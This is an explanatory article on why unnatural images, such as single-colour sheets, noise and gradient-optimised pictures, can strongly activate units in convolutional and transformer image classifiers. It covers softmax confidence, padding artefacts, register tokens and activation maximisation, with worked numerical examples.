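# Unnatural images that strongly activate image classifiers

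## Activations, confidence and images outside the training data

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "lemon" or "fireboat". Engineers train it on labelled photographs rather than writing a rule for recognising each class. Training adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, until the program's answers mostly match the labels. The most important classifiers for this subject are convolutional neural networks, which pass a picture through a series of layers, each computing new numbers from the output of the layer before.

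An image classifier will process any grid of pixels of the right size, and nearly all possible grids look nothing like a photograph. Researchers have found that some of these unnatural images (plain sheets of colour, noise patterns, pictures that a computer has built up step by step) activate parts of a network more strongly than any photograph in a large collection. Some of them also receive a confident label for an object that is not there, while others get no confident label, however strongly the network responds to them.

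### From pixels to class scores

A colour picture reaches the network as whole numbers between 0 and 255, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, a Stanford lecture (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of an 800 by 600 pixel picture, which is 1.44 million numbers.

The basic operation on these numbers is the convolution. A filter is a small block of weights, say 5 pixels high, 5 wide and 3 colours deep, which makes 75 weights. The network lays the filter over one patch of the picture, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, and adds up the 75 products and one more number, the bias. The sum is high when the patch has large values where the weights are positive and small values where they are negative. The network then moves the filter along and applies the same weights to the next patch. In a picture of 32 by 32 pixels,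 a 5-by-5 filter fits in 28 by 28 positions, so it produces a map of 784 sums. *Image Classification with CNNs* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025), a companion lecture, works through this case.

An activation function follows each sum. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones alone. For a patch *x*, filter weights *w* and bias *b*, the output is

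$$a = \max(0,\; w \cdot x + b).$$

The ReLU sets no upper limit on *a*.

A channel is the map that one filter produces. A unit is one channel of a convolutional layer, or one neuron of a fully connected layer, in which every neuron has a weight for every number in the layer before. A unit's activation is its output for a given input. A channel outputs many numbers for one picture, so anyone who reports its activation has to choose between the peak (the largest value on the map) and the spatial mean (the average over the map). The choice can change which of two pictures activates the channel more. For example, a channel with 784 positions might output 10 at one position of a photograph and 0 everywhere else, but 2 at every position of a plain sheet of colour. The photograph then has the higher peak (10 against 2), but the sheet has the higher spatial mean (2 against about 0.013).

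Later layers apply filters to the channels of earlier ones, so each number they produce depends on a wider patch of the original picture. With 3 by 3 filters and no other operation between them, a number in the tenth layer depends on a patch of 21 by 21 pixels. Pooling layers widen the patch faster. A typical pooling layer halves the height and width of each channel by keeping only the largest value in each 2 by 2 block. First-layer filters often end up matching edges at some angle or pairs of opposing colours, according to Li and colleagues, whereas deeper layers tend to respond to larger structures such as eyes or letters.

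Near the end the network has reduced the picture to a single list of activations, often by averaging each remaining channel over all its positions. These are the penultimate features, written *h* below. The last layer multiplies them by a table of weights *W* and adds biases to get one score per class:

$$z = Wh + b.$$

The scores *z* are the logits. This step has no ReLU, so a penultimate feature raises or lowers each logit in proportion to the feature's size.

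Convolutional networks dominated computer vision from about 2012 to 2020, and transformers have since replaced them in much of the field. Transformer classifiers mix information between image patches differently, but they too normally end with a list of features that a linear layer turns into logits.

### From scores to confidence

Logits can be any number, positive or negative. To read them as probabilities, the classifier applies the softmax function, which for *K* classes gives class *k* the probability

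$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}.$$

The probabilities are all positive and add up to one. The largest is the classifier's confidence, and its class is the predicted label.

In an example from Li and colleagues, a classifier with three classes gives a photograph of a cat logits of 3.2 for cat, 5.1 for car and −1.7 for frog. Raising *e* to each of these gives 24.5, 164.0 and 0.18, which sum to 188.7, and dividing by the sum gives probabilities of 0.13, 0.87 and 0.00. The classifier therefore labels the cat a car, with 87% confidence. In training, the penalty for the photograph is the negative logarithm of the probability of the right class, here 2.04. Training changes the weights to reduce the average penalty over all the training photographs.

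Only the differences between logits matter to the result. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by the exponential of the largest logit makes this plain. If class *k* has the largest logit, then

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq k} e^{-(z_k - z_j)}},$$

and the logits appear only as gaps between the winner and each of its rivals. In a course example from UC Berkeley, logits of 1, −2 and 3 give probabilities of 0.118, 0.006 and 0.876. Logits of 101, 98 and 103 would give the same three probabilities. *Robust Calibration of Large Vision-Language Adapters* (2024) contains the general proof: adding a constant to every logit multiplies every exponential by the same factor, and the factor cancels.

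Multiplying the logits, by contrast, widens the gaps between them. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give a confidence of 67%, and five times those logits (10, 5 and 0) give 99.3%. *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (2022) proves that multiplying the logits by any factor above one keeps the predicted label and never lowers the confidence. Knowing only that the logits are larger is therefore not enough to determine how the confidence changes.

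Confidence also stops being informative near 100%, where further growth in the largest logit barely changes the probability. With three classes, a logit lead of 10 over both rivals gives 99.99%, and a lead of 20 gives a figure that rounds to 100%. *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* (2019) identifies this as a drawback of softmax at limited decimal precision.

### What the training photographs cover

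Much of the research on unnatural images uses classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that dates from 2009. The commonly used version, ImageNet-1k, has 1,000 classes of animals, plants, foods, tools and environments such as lakesides and valleys. It contains over 1 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images (*Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset*, 2024). The dataset became prominent through an annual contest that began in 2010 and drew more than fifty institutions. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) recounts the contest's history.

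None of the 1,000 classes means "nothing" or "something else". Softmax divides a total probability of one among the classes, so a blank sheet gets a label just as a photograph does, though the confidence varies. If 999 classes have equal logits, the remaining class needs a logit about 6.9 higher to reach 50% confidence and about 11.5 higher to reach 99%.

A training set of a million photographs contains a tiny fraction of the images a classifier can take as input. ImageNet classifiers commonly take images of 224 by 224 pixels. Each image consists of 150,528 numbers with 256 possible values each, so the number of possible images has more than 362,000 digits. Even all the photographs ever taken would be a negligible share of them.

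Photographs are special because of their structure, not their number, since any million pictures would be a negligible share of all possible images. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually belong to the same surface under the same light, so they have similar values, with abrupt changes along edges. Pixels picked independently at random have no such regularities, and *The Manifold Perspective on Representation Learning*, a textbook chapter, notes that they are very unlikely ever to form a natural-looking image. Photographs occupy a thin, highly structured region, and training checks the network's answers only at points inside it. The network computes activations and logits for all other images by the same arithmetic, but training has not directly tested those outputs.

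### Kinds of unnatural image

In a single-colour image, every pixel has the same value. Black, white and grey count as colours, and with 256 levels each of red, green and blue, there are about 16.8 million such images. In a random noise image, each pixel value is drawn independently, for instance with equal chances for every number from 0 to 255. Simple patterns such as stripes, checkerboards and smooth gradients have more structure than either, and a short formula can describe them, but they show no scene.

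To make an optimised image, someone chooses a unit in the network and starts from noise or plain grey. A program computes how a tiny change in each pixel would alter the unit's activation, shifts every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats these steps, often hundreds of times. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) describes this as running the usual process in reverse, from an activation back to an image. Feature visualisation uses optimised images to show what a unit responds to.

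A fooling image is one that people cannot recognise but that a classifier assigns to a class with high confidence. The term describes the classifier's output, regardless of how the image was made, so an optimised image or a noise image may or may not be a fooling image.

Three further terms come from neighbouring fields of research:

- An **out-of-distribution (OOD) input** is an input unlike those in the classifier's training data. Tests of detection use a stricter meaning, an input that contains none of the classifier's classes. An OOD detector is a score and a threshold for rejecting such inputs.
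- An **adversarial example** is a correctly classified image that someone has changed slightly so that the classifier gives a wrong label. Manning's *Adversarial examples* has a looser definition, covering any specially constructed input that makes a classifier fail badly, and by that standard many fooling images would qualify.
- A **shortcut feature** is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but fails when conditions change. Water would be a shortcut feature for "fireboat" if a classifier relied on it and then missed a fireboat in dry dock.

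### Three ways of being anomalous

When people call an image anomalous for a classifier, they may be referring to the activation of some unit, the confidence of the prediction, or the position of the image's features in the penultimate layer.

A unit's natural maximum is the highest activation it reaches on a stated set of photographs, such as the ImageNet validation set. It serves as a baseline for judging whether an activation is extreme. If the natural maximum is 10 and a coloured sheet produces 30, the sheet's activation is three times the natural maximum. This ratio depends on the set of photographs as well as the unit, because adding photographs can raise the maximum but never lower it. It also describes only one unit among thousands, and most of the others may have ordinary activations on the same image.

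Confidence summarises the whole network's output in one number, and it is a poor guide to whether an image is unusual. High confidence is normal on ordinary photographs, so it does not distinguish a fooling image from them, even though nothing in the fooling image justifies it. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) traces the difficulty to the common assumption that test inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. When that assumption fails, confidence values can mislead.

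A small invented network shows how far activation and confidence can diverge. Its three classes are cat, car and frog, and one unit in its penultimate layer has a natural maximum of 10. This unit has a weight of 0.5 to every class, so it adds half its activation to each logit. The rest of the network contributes 6, 1 and 0 to the three logits on a photograph of a cat, and 1, 0.5 and 0 on a coloured sheet.

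| Input | Unit's activation | Weights to cat, car, frog | Logits | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a cat | 4 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 8, 3, 2 | 99.1% |
| Coloured sheet | 30 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 16, 15.5, 15 | 50.6% |
| Coloured sheet, altered weights | 30 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 | 16, 12.5, 12 | 95.4% |

The sheet drives the unit to three times its natural maximum and produces a top logit twice as high as the photograph's, yet the confidence is only about half, because the unit raises the logits of all three classes together. The last row changes two weights by 0.1 each. The same activation of 30 then widens cat's lead over each rival by 3, which is enough to turn a low-confidence answer into a high-confidence one. Whether a huge activation matters for the label therefore depends on how unevenly it changes the class logits.

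The position of the penultimate features is harder to picture, because it involves all the features at once. Each image gives one point *h* in a space with as many dimensions as there are features, and normal images form clusters in that space. A standard measure of how far a point lies from a cluster is the Mahalanobis distance,

$$d(h) = \sqrt{(h - \mu)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu)},$$

where *μ* is the average of the cluster's points and the matrix *Σ* records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. Take two features that each average 4 on normal images, with a standard deviation of 2 and a natural maximum of 10, and suppose that one is usually low when the other is high (a correlation of −0.9). An image that gives 8 and 0 follows the usual pattern and has a distance of 2.1. An image that gives 8 and 8 breaks it, and its distance is 8.9. Neither feature exceeds its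 natural maximum in either image.

Conversely, a unit in an early layer may far exceed its natural maximum while later layers cancel most of the effect, leaving the penultimate features within their ordinary range. How strange an image looks also doesn't determine how unusual its features are. Salehi and colleagues point out that a sample may differ little from others in its raw pixels but greatly in the network's representation. It is also mathematically possible for a blank image to have features resembling those of a normal photograph. Tests of OOD detectors on blank images provide evidence that the three measurements can give conflicting results in real networks too.

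## How a network processes a single-colour image

The pixels of a single-colour image are all identical, so one can work out by hand much of what a convolutional network computes from it. Many edge filters give no response, and some colour filters can respond more strongly than they do to photographs.

### Filters on a constant patch

If every pixel in a patch has the same colour, all of a filter's red weights multiply the same red value, so we can add the red weights together first, and likewise the green and the blue. Writing *S* for each of these sums and *b* for the bias, the output before the ReLU is

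$$R\,S_R + G\,S_G + B\,S_B + b.$$

On a patch of constant colour, the arrangement of the weights within the filter doesn't affect its output. A 5-by-5 filter with 75 weights gives the same output as a filter with only three, one for each colour channel.

Edge filters such as the Prewitt, Sobel and Laplacian have weights that sum to zero, so on a constant patch they return only their bias. If the bias is zero or negative, the ReLU turns the output into zero. *Padding Aware Neurons* (Garcia-Gasulla, Gimenez-Abalos and Martin-Torres, 2023) reproduces several textbook examples, including the Prewitt filter for vertical edges, a 3-by-3 block with −1 in each cell of the left column, 0 in the middle column and 1 in the right column. If every value beneath it is *v*, the left column contributes −3*v* and the right column 3*v*, which cancel.

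A filter outputs zero for every single-colour image only if its weights sum to zero within each of the red, green and blue channels. Suppose the red weights sum to 1 and the green and blue weights to −0.5 each. The weights still sum to zero overall, so the filter outputs zero for black, white and every grey, which have equal amounts of red, green and blue. But it outputs 1 for pure red. Colour-opponent filters like this one often appear in the first layer of trained networks.

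For some first-layer filters, a single-colour image produces the highest possible output. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a filter's output is highest when each value is 1 where the filter's weight is positive and 0 where it is negative. If all the red weights are positive and all the green and blue weights are negative, no photograph can produce a higher output than a pure red image. More generally, when the weights for each colour share one sign, the strongest input is solid black, white, red, green, blue, yellow, cyan or magenta. If the weights for any colour have mixed signs, the strongest input is a pattern. Deeper units have no such simple rule, so researchers look for their strongest inputs by step-by-step optimisation.

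Away from the image borders, the filter covers an identical patch at every position, so its output channel is constant, and pooling keeps it constant. The next layer therefore also receives constant patches, and the same calculation applies with channels in place of colours. Without border effects, the convolutional part of the network is equivalent to a small network with three inputs, and each channel's maximum equals its spatial mean.

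### A red sheet and a photograph of a red object

For photographs, the peak and the mean of a filter's output usually differ a great deal. For example, a hypothetical filter computes the red value minus the average of the green and blue values, with no bias. It gives 0.075 for an ordinary, slightly warm pixel (0.5, 0.45, 0.4), 0.8 for a pixel on a red object (0.9, 0.1, 0.1), and 1 for pure red (1, 0, 0).

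If the object fills 20% of a photograph and ordinary pixels fill the rest, the channel has a peak of 0.8 and a spatial mean of

$$0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.075 = 0.22.$$

A red sheet gives 1 at every position, so its peak is 1.25 times the photograph's and its mean is about 4.5 times the photograph's. The mean is higher partly because the sheet's colour is 1.25 times as effective as the object's. The remaining factor of 3.6 arises because the sheet covers the whole image, while the object covers a fifth of it.

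Those figures compare the sheet with one photograph, but a natural maximum is the highest value in a whole collection, so one close-up filled by a red object is enough to set it. Such a close-up has a spatial mean of 0.8, and the sheet scores only 1.25 times as high on either measure. ImageNet has classes for strawberries and velvet, so its validation set is likely to contain close-ups like this. A photograph with an overexposed patch of pure red would match the sheet's peak exactly.

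In classifiers that average each channel over all spatial positions just before the final layer, a channel that is moderately active everywhere contributes more to the logits than one with a single sharp peak.

### Normalisation with fixed statistics

Real networks rescale their inputs, and one might expect this to bring an extreme colour back into the ordinary range. It doesn't.

Before the first filter, most classifiers subtract a fixed mean from each colour value and divide by a fixed standard deviation. The usual constants for ImageNet classifiers in PyTorch, a widely used software library, are means of 0.485, 0.456 and 0.406 for red, green and blue, and standard deviations of 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225. A pure red image enters the network as (2.25, −2.04, −1.80). A black image enters as (−2.12, −2.04, −1.80), far from zero. A warm grey image with values of about 124, 116 and 104 on the 0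 to 255 scale enters as zero.

This rescaling keeps the order of the values and the relative distances between them. It has the same effect as changing the first layer's weights and bias, so an edge filter whose weights sum to zero within each colour still returns only its bias.

Many networks also rescale the channels between layers. During training, batch normalisation takes each channel's mean and standard deviation over a batch of images, subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. It then multiplies the result by a learned scale *γ* and adds a learned shift *β*. Once training ends, the network no longer computes these statistics from its input. It uses fixed values *μ* and *σ*, averaged over the training photographs:

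$$y = \gamma\,\frac{a - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta.$$

When everything except *a* is fixed, this is the equation of a straight line. An activation far above any that the training photographs produced stays far above those.

In the red-sheet example, batch normalisation even increases the excess. Suppose for simplicity that every training photograph resembled the one with the red object. The filter's output would have a mean of 0.22 and a standard deviation of 0.29. With a scale of 1 and a shift of 0, the normalised output is 2.0 for the object's pixels, −0.5 for the ordinary pixels and 2.69 for the red sheet. The ReLU then sets the output for the ordinary pixels to zero.

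| | Peak, filter only | Mean, filter only | Peak, after normalisation and ReLU | Mean, after normalisation and ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph, 20% red object | 0.80 | 0.22 | 2.00 | 0.40 |
| Red sheet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.69 | 2.69 |
| Sheet divided by photograph | 1.25 | 4.5 | 1.34 | 6.7 |

The excess by mean grows from 4.5 to 6.7 because the subtraction and the ReLU together remove the weak response at most of the photograph's pixels.

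If the network instead computed its statistics from the red sheet alone, every value in the channel would equal the mean, the subtraction would leave zero everywhere, and only the shift *β* would remain. The excess therefore depends on the network normalising the sheet with statistics from other images.

### False edges at the border

A 3-by-3 filter centred on a pixel at the edge of an image extends one pixel outside the image. Most convolutional networks fill this margin with zeros (zero padding), which keeps the channels from shrinking at every layer. Zero padding breaks the uniformity of a single-colour image, which the calculation above relied on.

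The Prewitt filter returns 0 in the interior of a sheet whose value after normalisation is *v*. At the left border, its left column lies over the padding zeros and contributes nothing, so the output is 3*v*. The output is −3*v* at the right border and 2*v* in the top left corner. If *v* is positive, the ReLU removes the right-hand response, leaving a bright line down the left side of the channel. If *v* is negative, as on a dark sheet, the line appears on the right. In both cases the filter responds as it would to a real edge, though the image contains none.

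The warm grey sheet that enters the network as zeros matches the padding, and so avoids a false edge, only in the first layer. In *Mind the Pad*, Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) followed an all-zero input through a convolutional network that detects traffic lights in road scenes, averaging the channels in each layer. The first layer's average was constant. In the second, a border one position wide appeared, lower than the interior on the left and higher on the other three sides. It appeared because the first layer's biases had turned the zeros into other values, which no longer matched the padding. In later layers the border grew thicker and split into several lines, and by the eighth the lines were spreading inwards.

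These lines affected what the detector could find. It correctly labelled every position of the empty input as background, but its traffic-light scores were much lower in a band near the top. In a real road scene, a clearly visible traffic light inside that band scored only 7%, and the detector found it again when the picture was moved up or down. Mirror padding, which fills the margin with copies of the values next to it, keeps every channel constant for a constant input. After the detector was retrained with mirror padding, its average precision (requiring the standard 50% overlap between predicted and true boxes) rose from 49.6% to 57%.

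Border effects damage a detector more than a classifier because a detector has to judge each position separately, but classifiers have them too. Alsallakh and colleagues found similar lines building up layer by layer in ResNet-18, a classifier trained on ImageNet. They also found that the usual input size of 224 by 224 pixels makes the padding uneven in ResNet and MobileNet classifiers, because whenever these networks halve the resolution, the filters cover the zeros on the top and left but not those on the bottom and right. Enlarging the images by one pixel in each dimension, without adding picture content, makes the padding even. Retraining ResNet-50 at that size raised its accuracy from 75.65% to 76.01%.

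The influence of the false edges can also reach the middle of the image. The last channels of a ResNet classifier with the usual input size have only 7 by 7 positions, 24 of which touch the border. Each layer of 3-by-3 filters carries it one position further in, so four such layers at this resolution can reach the centre.

Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, showed how systematic the resulting variation is. They froze two ImageNet classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet-152, and trained one small extra layer to predict each position's left-to-right coordinate from their activations. On completely white images, the rank correlation between the predicted and true coordinates was 0.99 for ResNet-152 and 0.87 for VGG16. On completely black images, the figures were 0.99 and 0.75. The same small layer scored zero when given only the pixels,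 because they are all alike. Rank correlation depends only on the order of the values, so the differences between positions could be small, but they were regular enough to recover the coordinate.

When the same researchers removed the padding from VGG16, the correlation on photographs fell from 0.74 to 0.38. That comparison is not quite fair, because the network had been trained with padding. In a follow-up, *Position, Padding and Predictions*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) trained a small classifier from scratch with each kind of padding and with none. The correlation was 0.41 with zero padding, 0.21 with mirrored values and 0.20 without padding, which supports the earlier conclusion that zero padding is a major source of the information.

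The follow-up also tested plain colour as a background by pasting small photographs onto black, white or average-coloured canvases and training ResNet-18 classifiers to label them. On the largest canvas, where the photograph covered 1/169 of the area, classifiers without padding reached 78.8% accuracy on black, 48.7% on the average colour and 24.9% on white. With zero padding, all three scores were between 79% and 82%. The researchers attribute the lower scores to noisy activations that non-zero canvases create around the edge of the photograph. Black had an advantage because it was the only canvas that entered the network as zero, not because it was dark. The researchers had normalised the photograph but not the canvas. If they had normalised both, the average colour would have entered as zero instead.

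According to *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021), position information remains after each channel is averaged over all its positions, because the network encodes it channel by channel. If one channel is active mainly at the left border and another mainly at the top, their averages still differ. Responses to a false frame can therefore reach the penultimate features of a blank image.

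Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues searched three ImageNet classifiers for filters whose output at a padded border differs clearly from even their most extreme outputs elsewhere. They found 81 in ResNet-50, 138 in MobileNetV3 and 58 in GoogLeNet, roughly 2% of the filters they examined. They then switched only those 81 filters in ResNet-50 to mirrored padding. Over the ImageNet validation set, the total probability assigned to "cheetah" rose by 10%, while the total for "drum" fell by 9%. But the predicted label changed for only 67 of the 5,000 photographs whose logits changed most. A photograph contains plenty of other evidence about its class. In a single-colour image, the false frame created by padding is the only structure, so the same filters could have more influence there, but the experiment did not include such images.

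### Measured responses to colour and brightness

The calculations so far show what filters of a certain form must do, but not how many units in a trained network take that form. Engilberge, Collins and Süsstrunk (2017), in *Color Representation in Deep Neural Networks*, came closest to measuring that number. They worked mainly with VGG-19 and reached similar conclusions for AlexNet, both ImageNet classifiers of the early 2010s. They compared each unit's average activation on colour photographs with its average on greyscale copies, using the spatial mean for convolutional channels. They called a unit colour-sensitive if the difference exceeded two standard deviations of the differences in its layer. About 7.1% of the units in each layer met this criterion.

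The threshold adapts to each layer, so the 7% figure is better evidence that a minority of units stand out from the rest of their layer than that 7% of a network deals with colour. If the differences in a layer followed a bell curve centred on zero, 4.6% of units would pass however weak the effect of colour was. In absolute terms, the average sensitivity to colour fell with depth.

The researchers then gave the network 100 single-colour images, covering the full circle of hues at maximum saturation and brightness, and recorded the activations of the colour-sensitive units. Most units responded best to one or two hues, even in deep layers. For example, one channel in the last convolutional layer responded to plain yellow, and the photographs that activated it most were of yellow buses. Another unit responded to almost every hue except one. The single-colour image that most activates such a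 unit is therefore a poor guide to the objects it responds to in photographs.

Some colour-sensitive units did not respond to any of the 100 sheets. Engilberge and colleagues suggest that these units need shape or texture as well as colour. The constant-patch calculation shows one simple way this could happen. A second-layer filter could take its input from a red detector, with a weight of 8 at the centre and −1 at each of the eight surrounding positions. This filter would be sensitive to colour, because it would respond to a small red spot on a grey background but not to the same spot in grey. It would not respond to a red sheet, because its weights sum to zero.

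The tests used only fully saturated hues, and in deeper layers the most extreme colour need not produce the strongest response. Layers of ReLUs can build a unit that responds only to a middle range. For a brightness *v* between 0 and 1, take

$$a(v) = \max(0, v - 0.3) - 2\max(0, v - 0.5) + \max(0, v - 0.7).$$

The response is zero up to a brightness of 0.3, rises to 0.2 at a brightness of 0.5, falls back to zero at 0.7 and stays there. A search restricted to all-black and all-white images would find no response.

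Kaunismaa and Guerzhoy (2023) observed units of this kind in *How do ConvNets Understand Image Intensity?* They generated greyscale images of a plain circle among scattered noise squares and assigned classes to alternating bands of the circle's brightness. One class, for instance, covered values of 0 to 30, 120 to 150 and 210 to 240. The larger of their two networks labelled 98.2% of test images correctly, and channels in an intermediate layer of the smaller one each responded to a particular range of brightness. The task required the networks to learn such ranges, but ImageNet labels rarely depend on exact brightness. The experiment therefore shows what convolutional units can learn, but not how common these units are in ordinary classifiers.

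No published study appears to compare each unit's response to single colours with its strongest response to natural images. Engilberge and colleagues plotted activations on single-colour images and showed the top photographs for six units, but did not compare the two activations. So it is unknown how often a single-colour image activates a unit more strongly than every photograph in a collection, even for old and heavily studied networks such as VGG-19.

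The measurement would take little compute, since sixteen levels each of red, green and blue give 4,096 sheets, fewer than a tenth of the 50,000 validation photographs needed for the natural maxima. It would need separate values for peak and mean, which can differ as much as they do in the red-sheet example. It would also need to separate border positions from interior ones, or some of the highest responses would come from padding and have little to do with colour.

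### Uniform patches in vision transformers

A vision transformer first cuts the image into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and converts each into a list of numbers called a token. The patches do not overlap and need no padding, so a single-colour image gains no false edges and every patch produces the same token. The network then adds a different position code to each token, and only these codes distinguish one part of the image from another. Later layers mix information between tokens through an operation called attention, and a separate class token usually collects the information for the final label.

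Some of the largest activations in these networks occur in uniform areas of photographs. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) measured the norm of each token, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. In DINOv2, a large network that learns from unlabelled photographs, most tokens had norms below 100, while 2.37% had norms above 150 and formed a clearly separate group. These large tokens had roughly ten times the usual norm and appeared at patches that closely resembled their neighbours, typically in plain backgrounds. Similar tokens occurred in OpenCLIP, which learns from captioned images, and in DeiT-III, which learns from class labels.

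The large tokens contained less information about their own patch than other tokens did, which suggests that these activations are not a strong response to the plain patch itself. A simple classifier could identify a token's position 42% of the time for normal tokens and 23% for large ones, and reconstructing the patch's pixels was also harder from large tokens. But the large tokens contained much more information about the picture as a whole. From a single token, a classifier could name the type of aircraft in a photograph with 79% accuracy if the token was large and 17% if it was normal. Darcet and colleagues infer that the network reuses tokens whose patches add little, storing information about the whole image in them.

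Their remedy was to add a few spare tokens, called registers, that correspond to no part of the image. Networks trained with registers had no abnormally large image tokens. Accuracy on ImageNet hardly changed (84.7% with and without registers for DeiT-III), though performance on tasks that depend on local detail often improved. In DINOv2, the large tokens emerged only in the three largest of six model sizes, and only after a third of the training.

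In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) examined OpenCLIP on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and found fewer than ten neurons in one middle layer that were consistently very active wherever a large token appeared. To test whether these neurons caused the large tokens, the researchers copied each neuron's highest activation to a position they chose and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. The large token moved to the chosen position. When they moved it to an extra token outside the image, the network's accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 71.3% without retraining. When they set the neurons to zero at every position, accuracy dropped by about 20%. The network depends on these extreme activations to classify normal photographs, but it doesn't matter much where they occur.

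The number of such tokens in a network depends partly on how they are defined. Darcet and colleagues chose the cutoff of 150 by hand for DINOv2, and Jiang and colleagues used 75 for OpenCLIP. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026), which covers several architectures, instead takes the top 2% of norms in each model and compares how similar those tokens and the remaining ones are. This avoids a hand-picked cutoff, but it counts 2% of tokens as outliers in every model, even one whose norms are all much alike, so the percentage alone cannot show whether a network has the problem.

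Large tokens tend to appear at patches that match their neighbours, and in a single-colour image every patch does. The main experiments used only photographs, so they do not show whether a single-colour image would produce the usual few large tokens, many more, or none. A large token in such an image would be weak evidence that the network responds to the image as unusual, because the same neurons are just as active on the plain background of an ordinary photograph. It would not imply a large logit either, because many vision transformers rescale every token to a standard spread before the last layer.

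## Why optimised images exceed the response to any photograph

A single-colour image has no texture or shape, so it cannot strongly activate a unit that depends on them. Researchers search among all possible images with a method called activation maximisation, which produces optimised images. In InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), an ImageNet classifier from the mid-2010s, the optimised images gave activations about ten times as high as those from the most strongly activating photographs. Comparisons in other networks have found much smaller differences, and in one of them the photographs gave higher activations than the optimised images.

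### Climbing the gradient

Activation maximisation keeps the network's trained weights fixed and changes only the image. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey, defines the goal as

$$x^* = \arg\max_x\; a(x),$$

where *a(x)* is the chosen unit's activation for image *x*. No formula gives the answer directly for a deep network, so a program searches for it:

1. Fill an image with random pixel values or a plain colour.
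2. Run the network on the image and record *a(x)*.
3. Compute the gradient ∂*a*/∂*x*, which lists how fast the activation would rise with each pixel value.
4. Add a small multiple *η* of the gradient to the image.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the activation no longer rises much or after a set number of steps.

Step 3 takes little computation because the procedure that computes gradients for training also gives the derivative with respect to every pixel value in one backward pass through the network.

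Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) introduced the method in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. They tested it on networks with three hidden layers, trained on 28 by 28 pixel handwritten digits and 12 by 12 pixel patches of natural images. A weighted sum can grow without limit if pixel values can, so after each step they rescaled the image to the average norm, or overall magnitude, of the training examples. They ran the search from nine random starting images per unit, and most runs ended at roughly the same pattern with similar activations. This surprised them because the activation of a third-layer unit could easily have had many separate peaks.

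Starting from a single-colour image can restrict optimisation in a convolutional network. Suppose the aim is to raise a channel's spatial mean. If the network never reduces its resolution, the gradient on a single-colour image is the same at every pixel away from the borders, so every step produces another single-colour image. If the network halves its resolution four times, the gradient repeats every 16 pixels. Starting from random noise breaks this symmetry. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, suspect that resolution-reducing layers are also an important cause of the fine, repetitive noise in many optimised images, because these layers create checkerboard patterns in the gradient.

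### What to maximise

The program can maximise a channel's output at one position, which changes only the patch of the image that affects that output. If it maximises the channel's mean output across all positions, a response at any position raises the mean, so the pattern tends to spread over the whole image. Olah and colleagues used this mean for most of their pictures.

The program generates an image for a class by maximising the class's logit. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from an image of zeros, which corresponds to the average training image. They chose the logit over the softmax probability because a program can raise the probability just by lowering the other classes' logits. With logits of 5, 4 and 4, the first class has a probability of 58%. Lowering the other two logits to 0 raises it to 98.7%, though the image contains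 no more evidence for the first class. Olah and colleagues also got better-looking images from logits, but they mention another possible reason, that the softmax makes the search harder.

### Why many small changes add up

A unit that computes a plain weighted sum of the pixels is enough to show how an optimised image can pull far ahead. Suppose the unit has *d* weights, each either +*m* or −*m*. Now change every pixel value by *e*, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Each change adds *e·m*, so the activation rises by

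$$e \cdot m \cdot d.$$

If a coin flip decides the direction of each change, the gains and losses mostly cancel. The average effect is zero, and its typical size (the standard deviation) is

$$e \cdot m \cdot \sqrt{d}.$$

Aligning the changes with the weights therefore has √*d* times the effect of random changes of the same size. For a 224 by 224 colour image, *d* is 150,528 and √*d* is about 388. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and both *e* and *m* are 0.01, the aligned change adds 15.1 to the activation, whereas a random change typically moves it by 0.04. A change of 0.01 is less than three steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

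Photographs are not random, so we also need a way to compare an optimised image with a photograph. Leaving out the bias, the weighted sum equals

$$w \cdot x = \lVert w \rVert \, \lVert x \rVert \cos\theta,$$

where *θ* is the angle between the list of weights and the list of pixel values, measured from the average image. As Erhan and colleagues noted, the strongest input of a given norm for a first-layer unit is proportional to the filter itself, which makes cos *θ* equal to 1. If the best photograph of the same norm has a cosine of 0.1, the optimised image produces ten times its activation. An image proportional to the filter could also match the photograph's activation with a tenth of the contrast.

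A photograph's cosine with the unit's weights is usually well below 1 because much of the photograph's contrast comes from backgrounds, shadows and other objects, which increase its norm but contribute little to the unit's response. The cosine is even lower if the weights vary sharply from pixel to pixel, because neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be similar.

This reasoning also applies to deep networks, because a deep network behaves much like a weighted sum over small changes to the image. Unnatural images with extreme activations should therefore be plentiful. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) credits Goodfellow and colleagues with making this argument in 2014.

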